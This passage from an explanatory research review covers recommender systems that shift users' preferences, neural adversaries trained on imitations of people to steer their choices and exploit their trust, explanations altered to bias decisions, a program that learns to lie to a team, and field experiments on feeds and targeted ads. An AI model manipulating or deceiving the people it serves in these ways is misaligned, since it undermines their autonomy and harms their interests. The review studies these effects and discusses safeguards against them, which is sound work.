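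Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a much cruder method, which recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks to the source with the best record. It earned a similar amount of reward. They find this worrying because training repeatedly led to tampering even though a harmless strategy was nearly as good. But the result also suggests that a platform might lose little by forbidding tampering, at least in a case like this one.

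### A penalty for preference shifts

One could reward the system according to what the user would have liked at the start, and ignore any later change in taste. But Kasirzadeh and Evans note that a user who became interested in politics on their own would still get hardly any political articles.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a more flexible approach, in which a platform forecasts how a new recommender would change users' preferences before launching it. The platform can train a neural network on records of what users saw and chose, and have it infer their preferences at each step. It can then simulate the new recommender by having the network repeatedly predict a user's choice, add it to their history and update the inferred preferences.

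The platform also has to decide which preference shifts to worry about. Carroll and colleagues name "safe" shifts and treat large departures from them as suspect, rather than trying to define a bad shift. One safe option is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is the "natural shift", the change that would occur if the user saw a random selection of items. Their penalised system is rewarded for engagement under the user's current preferences and for choices the user would have valued under the initial and the natural preferences, with equal weight on each of the three.

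The researchers tested this on simulated users whose preferences tended to drift towards whatever the feed made convenient. With certain preferences, users also behaved less randomly, which made them more profitable. The table shows the value of the items that users chose, according to each set of preferences:

| System | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
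| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning without the penalty got the most engagement, but users ended up choosing things that their earlier selves would have given no value or a slightly negative one. The short-sighted system also shifted preferences, though less. The penalty largely prevented these shifts, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily.

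These results relied on the simulation's true rules for how preferences change, which no platform would know. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a network that had learned the rules from 7,500 recorded histories. The penalised system still did far better, scoring 15.52 against 3.36 on the three measures combined.

*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) shows mathematically why high ratings are poor evidence that a recommender serves people's existing tastes. In the paper's model, people come to like an item more if they already like it a little, and less if they already dislike it. A recommender can therefore earn high ratings by repeatedly showing any item the user mildly likes. By the paper's formula, a liking of 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1 grows to about 0.96 after 30 showings, if each showing has a modest effect (a step size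 of 0.1). The recommender could have earned equally high ratings with a different item, which would have left the user with different tastes. Dean and Morgenstern also design an alternative that keeps preferences roughly where they started, provided the catalogue is varied enough.

The main weakness of all this research is that its users are simulated. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that they built their news site so that users would change, Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the rule about partisanship themselves, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would learn to influence users. The simulations are good evidence that ordinary training methods can find and use a way to influence users when one exists, but they can't show how easily real people change. That requires experiments on people.

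### Changes that users welcome

Keeping preferences fixed, or close to what random recommendations would produce, would also prevent changes that people want. Someone who subscribes to a music service to get into jazz hopes their taste will change, and would gain little from a system that avoided changing it.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object to Carroll and colleagues' natural shift, among other proposals. They argue that a system can tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones only if it knows people's meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. A person may enjoy a film and wish they didn't. One author dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. People also care about how their preferences change, and may be happy to change through learning but not through someone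 else's scheme.

Clicks alone reveal little about whether users are happy with their own preferences, because a guilty pleasure looks the same in a log as any other. Ashton and Franklin suggest that platforms ask users directly. A service could tell a user that they seem to like 1970s musicals and ask whether this is a real interest or an accident. It could also warn users how a recommendation might change them, much as film ratings warn about content.

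This seems right as an account of what makes a change acceptable, but it would be hard to apply. A platform would first have to know how a recommendation changes people, and at present that knowledge comes mainly from models like Carroll and colleagues'. Users would also have to answer many questions. A deeper problem, which Ashton and Franklin raise themselves, is that a system rewarded for respecting meta-preferences might gain by changing those too. They consider meta-preferences more stable than ordinary preferences, but leave open how easily a recommender could shift them.

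### Reinforcement learning on real platforms

YouTube published two early examples. One helped retrieve candidate videos for the home page and the panel beside each video. It was trained on user activity in the 4 to 10 hours after a recommendation.

This system learned from logs of an earlier system's recommendations, which can lead it to copy that system's choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation with ten items worth between 1 and 10 points, in which the earlier system mostly showed the worst ones. A new system trained on its logs settled on items of middling value. When the training gave extra weight to items that the earlier system had rarely shown, the new system found the best one.

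In a live test on YouTube, the same correction nearly tripled the share of candidates from outside the most frequently suggested videos but had no clear effect on viewing time. A later refinement, which accounted for users seeing many videos at once, raised viewing time by 0.85%. According to the survey, the gains from successive versions should not be added up, because each version became the baseline for the next.

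The other system worked in the ranking stage. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) reports a three-week test on a small share of YouTube's users. The existing ranking model predicted immediate engagement. The new one instead estimated total engagement over several days, giving less weight to later visits. The network's design and inputs were otherwise the same. Users who got the new version spent more time in their sessions throughout the test.

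So changing the objective was enough to change behaviour, but the test can't show how. The system may have found videos that led naturally to others the user would enjoy, or it may have encouraged tastes that were easier to satisfy, and either would increase engagement time.

More recent examples also come from companies' own researchers. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, designed to increase the long-run value of relationships between viewers and creators. From July to October 2024, the company used it to increase revenue from live streams, randomly assigning more than 20 million users to it. A second test, on short videos, raised average watch time by 0.131% and the share of users who came back within a week by 0.021%. The paper describes the latter increase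 as highly significant for a service of that size.

*RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025), from the image-sharing service Pinterest, trains a reinforcement learning system on a simulated user to avoid experimenting on real users during training. The simulated user is an existing behaviour model. The system recommends an item, the model predicts the reaction, and the reward is a weighted sum of the predicted actions, like the ranking score of a feed. In an A/B test on a video streaming platform, the trained system increased the number of videos people watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81%. The paper calls its goal user satisfaction, but ten seconds of viewing is a very weak sign of that.

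This design limits how far the system can steer users. The simulated user's general interests stay fixed and the simulation ends when the user leaves, so the system can learn to prolong a visit but not to change someone's tastes over several months. But the limit is partly for convenience, and the paper presents optimisation within a session as a step towards optimisation over longer periods.

They also wrote in 2025 that reinforcement learning on the largest recommendation systems "remains scarce", because of the huge number of possible items and the cost of rebuilding existing software. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, add that some systems in use don't plan ahead even though they use reinforcement learning. Their main example is OneRec. They argue that such systems learn to match the scores of an existing ranking model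 instead of increasing long-term reward. So a company's statement that its feed uses reinforcement learning is not enough to show that the feed's training rewards changing its users. That also depends on what the reward is and how far ahead the system counts it.

Matveev and colleagues, most of whom work at the Russian company VK, built a music recommender that does look ahead. A like is worth one point, and listening to a whole track is worth a tenth of a point. The discount factor is 0.9, which was high enough to favour the provocative item in the two-item example, but this system only counts points until the end of the session. In one version, the system simulates how the listener would respond to several possible recommendations and picks the one with the highest predicted total. The researchers estimated its performance from recorded data and a model of listeners, and did not test it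 on live users.

None of these company papers reports whether users' preferences changed, or whether users would have approved of such a change. The public evidence is therefore not enough to determine whether deployed recommenders tamper with their users in Kasirzadeh and Evans' sense. A platform could investigate by keeping a random group of users on a short-sighted version of its recommender for a year, then comparing them with other users on their tastes and on how they say they would like their tastes to develop.

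Some platforms ask users what they think of the recommendations they get. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a short-video service that trained its recommender partly on answers to satisfaction questionnaires. In a seven-day test, satisfaction, watch time and time in the app all went up. The paper describes these gains as a sign of sustained value to users, though a week is too short to show that.

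Asking people for feedback is better than counting the minutes they spend, but it doesn't remove the system's incentive to change them. Krueger and colleagues observe that a system trained on human feedback can get more favourable answers by making people easier to satisfy. This applies equally to language models that companies train on users' approval.

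## Can a network trained on human choices steer real people in an experiment?

Simulated recommenders can learn to influence simulated users, but only because a programmer decided how those users would react. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) instead used records of real people's choices, then tried to steer other real people. Dezfouli and Nock worked at Data61, the digital research arm of Australia's national science agency (CSIRO), and Dayan at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Germany.

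### Imitate, then steer

The researchers first trained a recurrent neural network to imitate people, using records of them doing a simple task under ordinary conditions. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries forward a short list of numbers, its internal state, which summarises what has happened so far. At each step, the network received the person's last action and its result, then predicted the next action. The networks were tiny, and *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* lists between three and ten units for each.

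The researchers then stopped training the imitation and used reinforcement learning to train a second network, the adversary, to steer it. At each step the adversary chose the imitation's next input, such as a reward or a symbol on a screen. The adversary scored points when the imitation did what the researchers wanted. Training the adversary on people would have taken far too long, because it required hundreds of thousands of steps.

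Finally, the researchers tested the adversary on new volunteers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The volunteers now made the choices instead of the imitation. In two of the three tasks, the imitation followed each volunteer's actions and updated its internal state, which the adversary used to decide what that volunteer would see next.

### Two squares and fifty rewards

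In the choice task, volunteers chose 100 times between a square on the left and a square on the right. A smiley face meant they had earned a cent, and a sad face meant they had not. The adversary had to make them prefer one square, the target, while assigning exactly 25 rewards to each. With equal rewards, one would expect people to choose the target about 50% of the time, but the 157 volunteers chose it 70% of the time.

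The adversary did this by timing the rewards. It assigned rewards before each choice, and volunteers saw only the result for the square they picked. It could therefore "burn" a reward by placing it on the other square when the volunteer was likely to choose the target.

An invented example shows how much this can achieve. Suppose that in 50 rounds a volunteer is 90% likely to choose the target, and in the other 50 rounds is equally likely to choose either square. The adversary places all its rewards, for both squares, in the first kind of round:

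| | Target | Other square |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards assigned | 25 | 25 |
| Rewards found, on average | 22.5 | 2.5 |
| Times chosen, on average | 70 | 30 |
| Share of choices that pay | 32% | 8% |

The target now seems to give a reward four times as often as the other square, so the volunteer has a sensible reason to prefer it. The method depends on the adversary predicting when the volunteer is unlikely to choose the other square.

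Dezfouli and colleagues ran simulations to see which tactics the adversary had learned. It often started with a run of rewards on the target, then made them less frequent to save some for later. If the simulated player chose the other square, a short burst of rewards brought it back. Some simulated players tended to return to the target straight after an unrewarded try elsewhere, so the adversary used that moment to place a reward on the other square, where the player was unlikely to collect it.

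### Mistakes and trust

The second task tested self-control. Volunteers saw 350 symbols and had to press the space bar for the common ones (90% of the total) but not for the rare ones. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols. It received no information about individual volunteers, so it had to rely on how people behave in general.

Volunteers made 11.7 errors on average with the adversary's order and 9.5 with a random order. That is 23% more, but only about two extra errors in 350. The researchers left out anyone with 32 or more errors, which may have hidden part of the effect. People make more errors on the rare symbols as the task goes on, so the adversary moved more of these towards the end. It couldn't put them all together, because volunteers would probably have become alert.

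The third task was a ten-round investment game. In each round, the volunteer received 20 units of money, worth a cent each, and could send some to a trustee played by the computer. The experimenters tripled whatever the volunteer sent, and the trustee chose how much to return. The researchers trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' total earnings equal.

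The selfish adversary built trust before exploiting it. If a volunteer invested very little in the early rounds, the adversary returned up to 75% of the tripled sum to encourage larger investments. Later it cut its repayments sharply, and in the last round it returned nothing. It earned significantly more than either the fair adversary or a computer that repaid random amounts.

The fair adversary also needed volunteers to invest more. If someone invests 10 units, the trustee receives 30 and can return 10, leaving both players with 20. But if someone invests only 4, they have 16 left and the trustee has 12, so no repayment can make them equal. The fair adversary therefore repaid generously early on too, and it ended with a smaller gap in earnings than the selfish adversary or random repayment.

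Both adversaries steered people, but the selfish one comes much closer to manipulation, because it encouraged trust in order to abuse it.

### Why people were harder to steer than their imitation

In the choice task, the adversary got the imitation to choose the target 76.4% of the time, compared with 70% for people. The difference may be because the volunteers came from a different group than the 484 people whose choices had trained the imitation. It could also be because the adversary was trained on the imitation and could exploit its errors as well as the habits it had copied from people.

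Such errors are likely because the adversary creates situations that rarely occur in ordinary data. The network that imitates people was trained on few examples of these situations, so its predictions become less reliable where the adversary uses them most. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small partly to limit this problem.

The researchers also trained an adversary against Q-learning, the algorithm behind Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulated recommender. Psychologists often use it as a model of human learning. The researchers then swapped the two adversaries. The table shows how often each imitation chose the target:

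| | Imitation of Q-learning | Imitation of people |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary trained on Q-learning | 73.8% | 58.1% |
| Adversary trained on people | 55.2% | 76.4% |

Against Q-learning, the adversary assigned only a few rewards to the target square in the first half and none to the other square. That was enough to keep the algorithm choosing the target 70% to 80% of the time, so the adversary could use up the other square's rewards near the end. People have habits that simple Q-learning lacks, such as switching back and forth, so the adversary needed different tactics against them. However, the 58.1% figure comes from a simulation, because the researchers did not test the Q-learning adversary on live volunteers.

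Dan and Loewenstein (2019) had found something similar in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, which introduced the choice task. In their simulations, a fixed schedule of rewards designed for Q-learning made a Q-learner choose the target 64% of the time. A schedule designed for a different model of learning achieved 53%, less than the 55% from putting the target's rewards first and the other square's last.

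### A rule that worked as well as the network

Dan and Loewenstein also announced a competition in which researchers submitted ways of assigning the rewards, and the organisers tested them on 3,521 people. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes an entry that used a hand-written rule instead of a neural network. The rule got people to choose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly the rate that Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary had achieved.

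According to *Behind RaCaS*, an account of the rule's development, the idea came from test players who kept remarking that they had worked out the logic. The rule therefore gave players a pattern to find. Rewards on the target square arrived at regular intervals that slowly lengthened, and the pattern broke off if the player tried the other square. While players were confirming the pattern, the rule used up the other square's rewards.

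Players who chose each square about equally often earned 28 cents on average. The rest, who favoured one square, earned 24.6 cents, slightly less than the 25 cents expected from tossing a coin. This comparison can't prove that the bias lowered their earnings, since players weren't randomly assigned to be biased, but that explanation makes sense because a player who never chooses a square can't find its rewards.

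Researchers disagree about which kind of design worked best in the competition. In *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) conclude that it was designs based on mathematical models of choice. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that their rule, based on a psychological hunch, beat every other entry. They may disagree because the competition had two tracks, one for fixed schedules and one for schedules that responded to the player.

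A good idea about psychology can match a trained network on a simple task, but the network works without anyone having to think of the idea. Dezfouli and colleagues applied the same general method to choices, self-control and trust. A method that works across different tasks would be useful to a platform with thousands of different screens and offers.

### Changing an explanation to change a judgement

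Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested AI systems that give people advice and explain it, a use closer to everyday software. Some of these explanations show how much each fact counted for or against the recommendation. For example, a system that estimates income might show that a person's education pointed to a high income and their working hours to a low one.

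Each volunteer did one of four tasks: judging whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased, or whether it was toxic. Li and Yin first recorded how 272 people responded to different recommendations and explanations. They then trained a small neural network for each task to predict people's decisions, and the networks were right 65% to 79% of the time. Next, they had a program adjust the numbers in each explanation until the network predicted the decision they wanted. The recommendation stayed the same, and the altered explanation still had to support it overall.

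In one experiment, Li and Yin tried to make people's decisions unfair. In the reoffending task, for example, the altered explanations pushed people to predict that black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. Li and Yin compared these people with others who saw explanations from two standard methods, and measured unfairness as the difference between groups in false alarms and in missed cases. Altered explanations significantly increased the difference in false alarms in the income and reoffending tasks, and the difference in missed cases in the bias task. The evidence for the toxicity task was weaker.

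In another experiment, Li and Yin used the same technique to help people follow good advice and reject bad advice. Accuracy improved in every task except toxicity, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

People rated the altered explanations about as useful, transparent and trustworthy as the ordinary ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally didn't notice anything wrong. That seems likely, but the survey didn't ask whether an explanation looked altered. Customers who rate a system's explanations as helpful may still be following explanations designed to influence them.

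Other researchers have since combined a model of people with a program that uses it against them. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), a program joined a team that answered questions together. It predicted how much influence the team would give it after a true or a false answer, and used the predictions to choose which to give. *Descriptions of artificial opponents shape human competitive behaviour* (2026) describes two programs that played a bidding game against people. Both were based on a network trained on about 104,000 human moves. The one designed to win earned 171 points on average, and the one designed to imitate people lost 12. But the medians were much closer, at losses of 85 and 102 points, so a minority of games with very large gains probably accounts for much of the difference in averages.

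### Centaur and its critics

Each of these studies needed a model for its own task. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to build a model, Centaur, that would work for many tasks. They further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, all written out as text.

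For people it hadn't seen in training, Centaur's average log-loss was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for existing psychological models. This means it gave the choices people actually made a probability of roughly 64%, while the existing models gave them roughly 57%. It predicted better than the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where they were compared. It also handled some changes to the experiments, such as a familiar task retold with magic carpets, or a choice between three options instead of two.

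Critics doubted that Centaur had learned how people think. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions from four tasks or replaced them with an order to always answer "J". A person given that order would have behaved very differently, but Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the psychological models did. Xie and Zhu had already raised the same doubt in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. Centaur may rely partly on patterns in the answers, such as how often people repeat their last choice. It predicted better with the proper instructions, however, so it wasn't ignoring them completely.

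Jeffery Bowers and colleagues found in their own tests that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* that critics pointed to its ability to recall far more digits than people can. *Centaur: A model without a theory* makes the more basic objection that successful prediction isn't the same as explanation.

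A company doesn't need to explain people's behaviour to influence it. If people tend to repeat their last choice, a model that has learned only this habit can still help to time a reward. Centaur's shortcuts would matter more if someone used it to steer people, because steering creates unfamiliar situations in which old patterns may not hold. Binz and colleagues did not test Centaur this way, but they suggest using it to find experimental designs with the largest effects. A similar search could look for the most persuasive sales page.

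### What carries over to a platform

The choice task was unusually easy to influence in one respect, since nobody has a reason to prefer the left or the right square. Someone buying shoes has tastes, a budget and perhaps a friend's advice, and can visit another shop. The volunteers also had only cents at stake and depended on the adversary for all their information about the squares. Dezfouli and colleagues measured the volunteers' choices only during a short session, so the study is evidence that a network can change what people choose, but it doesn't show that the effect lasts or that a network can change what people want.

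But the adversary also had limits that a platform doesn't. It had to give both squares the same number of rewards, while a platform can promote one product as often as it likes. It had data on at most 100 choices from each person, far fewer than the past actions Meta's advertising models use. A platform can also test a strategy on live users and correct it when it fails, instead of relying on an imitation of them. These advantages make stronger steering plausible, but the experiment can't show how strong it would be. Field studies of feeds and ads are better evidence for that.

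Some people are also easier to steer than others. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues studied adversarial rewards in the choice and self-control tasks. They found that people's behaviour beforehand partly predicted how susceptible they were (a correlation of −0.60), and that 36% resisted. A platform could use such predictions to find its most susceptible users. George and colleagues propose using the same kind of model to protect users, by checking records of their behaviour for signs that someone is steering them with rewards. An outside auditor would need the platform's data to do this.

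Public or academic institutions supported all of this work, so business is not the only driver of research on influencing people. CSIRO, the Max Planck Society and the Humboldt Foundation helped to fund Dezfouli and colleagues, who declared no competing interests. The US National Science Foundation supported Li and Yin. Most of the institutions behind Centaur are universities and public institutes, although Google DeepMind also took part and the underlying language model came from Meta. The imitation method was also used earlier in psychiatry. *Models that learn how humans learn* (Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues, 2019) applied it to people with depression or bipolar disorder and to healthy volunteers.

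The researchers had scientific reasons for this work, and some wanted to protect people. Dezfouli and colleagues argue that finding the weaknesses in human choice helps us understand how people choose and detect attacks on their choices. In a CSIRO news release (2021), Dezfouli called the research "theoretical" but its implications "potentially quite staggering", and the agency called for proper governance. Still, the published method works for any goal that can be written as a reward, and a platform can use it without having funded the research.

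## How much do deployed feeds and targeted ads change what people do and think?

Experiments on real platforms suggest that feeds clearly affect how long people stay and that well-matched ads sell somewhat more. Effects on mood appear to be brief, and effects on political attitudes are usually small. Researchers disagree about whether feeds really have so little influence or the experiments fail to detect most of it.

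### Ads matched to personality

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) tested whether ads sell more when they suit the viewer's personality. Facebook let advertisers select people by what they had liked, but not by personality, so the researchers used a database that linked the likes of millions of users to their scores on a personality questionnaire. People who liked "Stargate", for example, tended to be introverted, and those who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted.

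In the first experiment, a week-long campaign for a British beauty retailer reached about 3.1 million women. The table shows the number of purchases per 100,000 women reached:

| | Introverted women | Extraverted women |
|---|---|---|
| Ad written for introverts | 15.9 | 11.4 |
| Ad written for extraverts | 8.1 | 14.4 |

Women who saw a matching ad were 1.54 times as likely to buy, but no more likely to click. Matching led to one extra purchase for every 19,000 women reached. The retailer still benefited, because the advertising cost per purchase fell from £10.41 to £7.80 for the introverted ad and from £15.93 to £8.32 for the extraverted one.

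But this experiment compared matching ads with ads written for the opposite personality, which few companies would choose to show. In another experiment, closer to normal practice, the researchers advertised a puzzle game to people who liked similar games and tended to be introverted. The company's usual ad offered "intense action", while the researchers wrote one offering a puzzle to wind down with after a hard day. The new ad raised installations by about 15%, from 0.32% to 0.37% of the people reached. Some of this gain may have come from the new ad being more appealing whatever the reader's personality, though Matz and colleagues report evidence that this wasn't the whole explanation.

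In the remaining experiment, which advertised a crossword app, matching raised installations by 31% overall, but the benefit came from people who prefer the familiar. People who like novelty installed the app slightly more often after seeing the mismatched ad (0.53%, against 0.48% for the matched ad), though this difference could be due to chance.

None of the three experiments included a group who saw no ad, so they can't show how many of the purchases the ads caused.

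### Who saw which ad?

Dean Eckles and colleagues objected that Facebook, not the researchers, had decided which members of each audience saw the ads. Its algorithm favours people who seem likely to respond. If one ad appeals to students and the other to parents, Facebook will show each ad mainly to the group it appeals to, so any difference in sales could come from the groups rather than the ads. Marketing researchers call this divergent delivery.

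In their *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues agreed that such algorithms can undermine field studies, but argued they were unlikely to explain these results. The results held after adjusting for age. To produce the pattern in the table, the algorithm would also have had to show the matching ad to keener buyers among both introverts and extraverts. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because the researchers couldn't assign individual people to ads.

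Researchers who use ad platforms still face the problem that the platforms may not distribute ads at random. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) describes an A/B test in which a platform showed competing ads to different kinds of people. Advertisers can still use such tests to find out which ad will do best on that platform, but not whether the ad itself made the difference. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* (2026) reports signs that Meta's ad manager did not distribute the study's ads at random. Meta supplied only totals, so the researchers couldn't work out how large the bias was.

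Surveys avoid this problem because the researchers choose what each person sees. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people rated AI-written iPhone ads that appealed to different personalities. The paper reports effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores vary. Moving up by 0.1 SD would take someone from the middle of a group past about another 4% of its members. People who were 1 SD more extraverted said they would pay about $33 more for the phone when the ad was written for extraverts. But they didn't have to spend the money, and the survey didn't measure how many more phones the ads would sell.

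### Time and attention

Feeds are easier to test than ads, because researchers can randomly assign people to different versions. During the 2020 US election, Meta's researchers and outside academics ran several such experiments together. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes the best known, which replaced the ranked feeds of some consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months, from 24 September to 23 December.

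People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both services and liked, shared and commented less. But the Instagram users among them spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). So some of the time that ranking brings to a platform comes from its competitors.

Smaller changes to ranking have much smaller effects. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings designed mainly to make feeds less divisive. A browser extension changed what 9,386 American adults saw on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 election. On average, people spent 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. X's own ranking evidently didn't maximise the time these users spent there,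 so making a feed less divisive need not reduce the time people spend on a platform.

### Mood

In January 2012, Facebook tried to change the mood of 689,003 users by holding back some of the positive or negative posts from their feeds for a week, without asking them first. Adam Kramer of Facebook, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in 2014 and called the effect emotional contagion. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per 1,000 in their own posts, and people who saw fewer negative posts used slightly fewer negative words. The effect was tiny, and what people write is an uncertain guide to how they feel. But the researchers pointed out that on a service as large as Facebook, even effects this small could alter hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

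In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 election campaign and asked them directly how they felt. *Science* published the experiment in 2025. A language model checked each political post for eight warning signs, such as hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and the researchers counted a post as hostile if it showed at least four. For seven days, their browser extension moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others' feeds.

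People rated their emotions from 0 to 100 in short surveys inside the feed. Those who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower and their sadness about 4 points lower than people with unaltered feeds, while those who saw more rated both higher by similar amounts. But a survey after the experiment showed no significant difference in emotions, so the effect probably faded quickly. Stray and colleagues also found no effect on well-being over six months.

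### Twitter's ranking and what users say they want

A feed could make people angry because they like reading angry posts. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025) tested this possibility on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users, the study collected the first ten tweets in the ranked timeline and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed, then asked the user about all of these tweets in random order.

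The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 SD) and more hostility towards readers' political opponents (0.24 SD). Readers felt angrier after reading the ranked tweets (0.27 SD), but also slightly happier (0.12 SD). They felt worse about their opponents (0.17 SD) and a little better about their own side (0.08 SD).

When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, users slightly preferred the ones from Twitter's ranked timeline to the ones from the chronological timeline (0.06 SD). But for political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 SD. Yet Twitter had found in internal tests that the ranked timeline kept people on the service longer.

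Milli and colleagues also worked out what each user would have seen if Twitter had picked the ten tweets that the user rated highest. This timeline was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Ranking by stated preference might therefore make a feed more pleasant but more one-sided. However, the test chose from only about 20 tweets per person, whereas a platform could look for civil posts from the other side among millions.

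People answered right after reading each tweet, so their answers are good evidence of an immediate reaction but can't show whether anyone's attitude had changed a week later.

### The 2020 experiments and Meta's emergency changes

Guess and colleagues found that after three months, people with the chronological feed didn't differ significantly from the others in political polarisation, knowledge of the election or turnout, even though they had seen quite different content. On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced uncivil content by almost half but increased content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds.

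Two related experiments on Facebook also had no measurable effect on polarisation. One removed all reshared posts, which reduced the share of content from untrustworthy news sources from 6.2% to 2.5%. The other cut posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third.

However, Meta changed its ranking while the experiments were running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that the company introduced 63 emergency measures around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud, and that Guess and colleagues had not reported them. In a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election and stayed lower until March.

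This matters because Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with the ranked feed, and reported that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feed. If the emergency measures had lowered that share by 24% throughout the experiment, Meta's usual ranking alone would have made it only about 22% smaller than in the chronological feed. This is a rough estimate, because just over half of the experiment took place after election day and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. But it suggests that Meta's usual ranking reduced untrustworthy content by much less than the reported 40.9%.

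Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, quoting The Wall Street Journal, reports that a *Science* editorial said the emergency measures might have swayed the paper's conclusions. The temporary feed was probably milder than the usual one, so the experiment may have missed some of the usual feed's influence on political attitudes. But Bagchi and colleagues measured what people saw, not what they thought, so their criticism doesn't show that the usual feed polarises anyone. It also seems less damaging to the experiments on reshares and like-minded sources, which compared one ranked feed with another, because the emergency measures presumably affected both feeds.

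### Moving hostile posts up and down

Piccardi and colleagues directly changed how many hostile posts appeared in people's feeds, and this did affect political attitudes. They measured affective polarisation (dislike of the other party and its supporters) by asking people to rate their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. After a week, people who had fewer hostile posts in their feeds rated the other party 2.1 points warmer than people with unaltered feeds did. Those who had more rated it 2.5 points colder, although the extension had added only about 11 hostile posts a day.

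The researchers equate each of these changes with three years or more of the long-term rise in American polarisation. This makes the effect sound more certain and lasting than the data justify, because the 95% confidence interval for the 2.1-point improvement runs from 0.15 to 4.06 and the final survey took place the day after the experiment ended. Changing the feed had no measurable effect on how much people used X, and 74% of participants noticed no difference in their experience, so a platform could make a similar change without most users realising.

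Stray and colleagues' six-month experiment tested five other ways to achieve this. Two favoured posts that showed qualities such as compassion or reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties, and a fourth replaced them with posts likely to interest both sides. The fifth added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

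Together, the rankings reduced the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 points out of 100, and reduced a broader index of polarisation by 0.027 SD. The study had ten main outcomes, chosen in advance, and with so many tests one statistically significant result can easily be luck. But all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, though only the one that demoted outrage and the one that added news had significant effects of their own.

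People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (0.038 SD), mainly because of the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. Someone who prefers a pleasant feed to a less divisive one might reasonably object, especially as participants didn't know which ranking they had.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Researchers designed the rankings tested in the Stray and Piccardi studies, but Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own ranking in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either the ranked "For you" or the chronological "Following".

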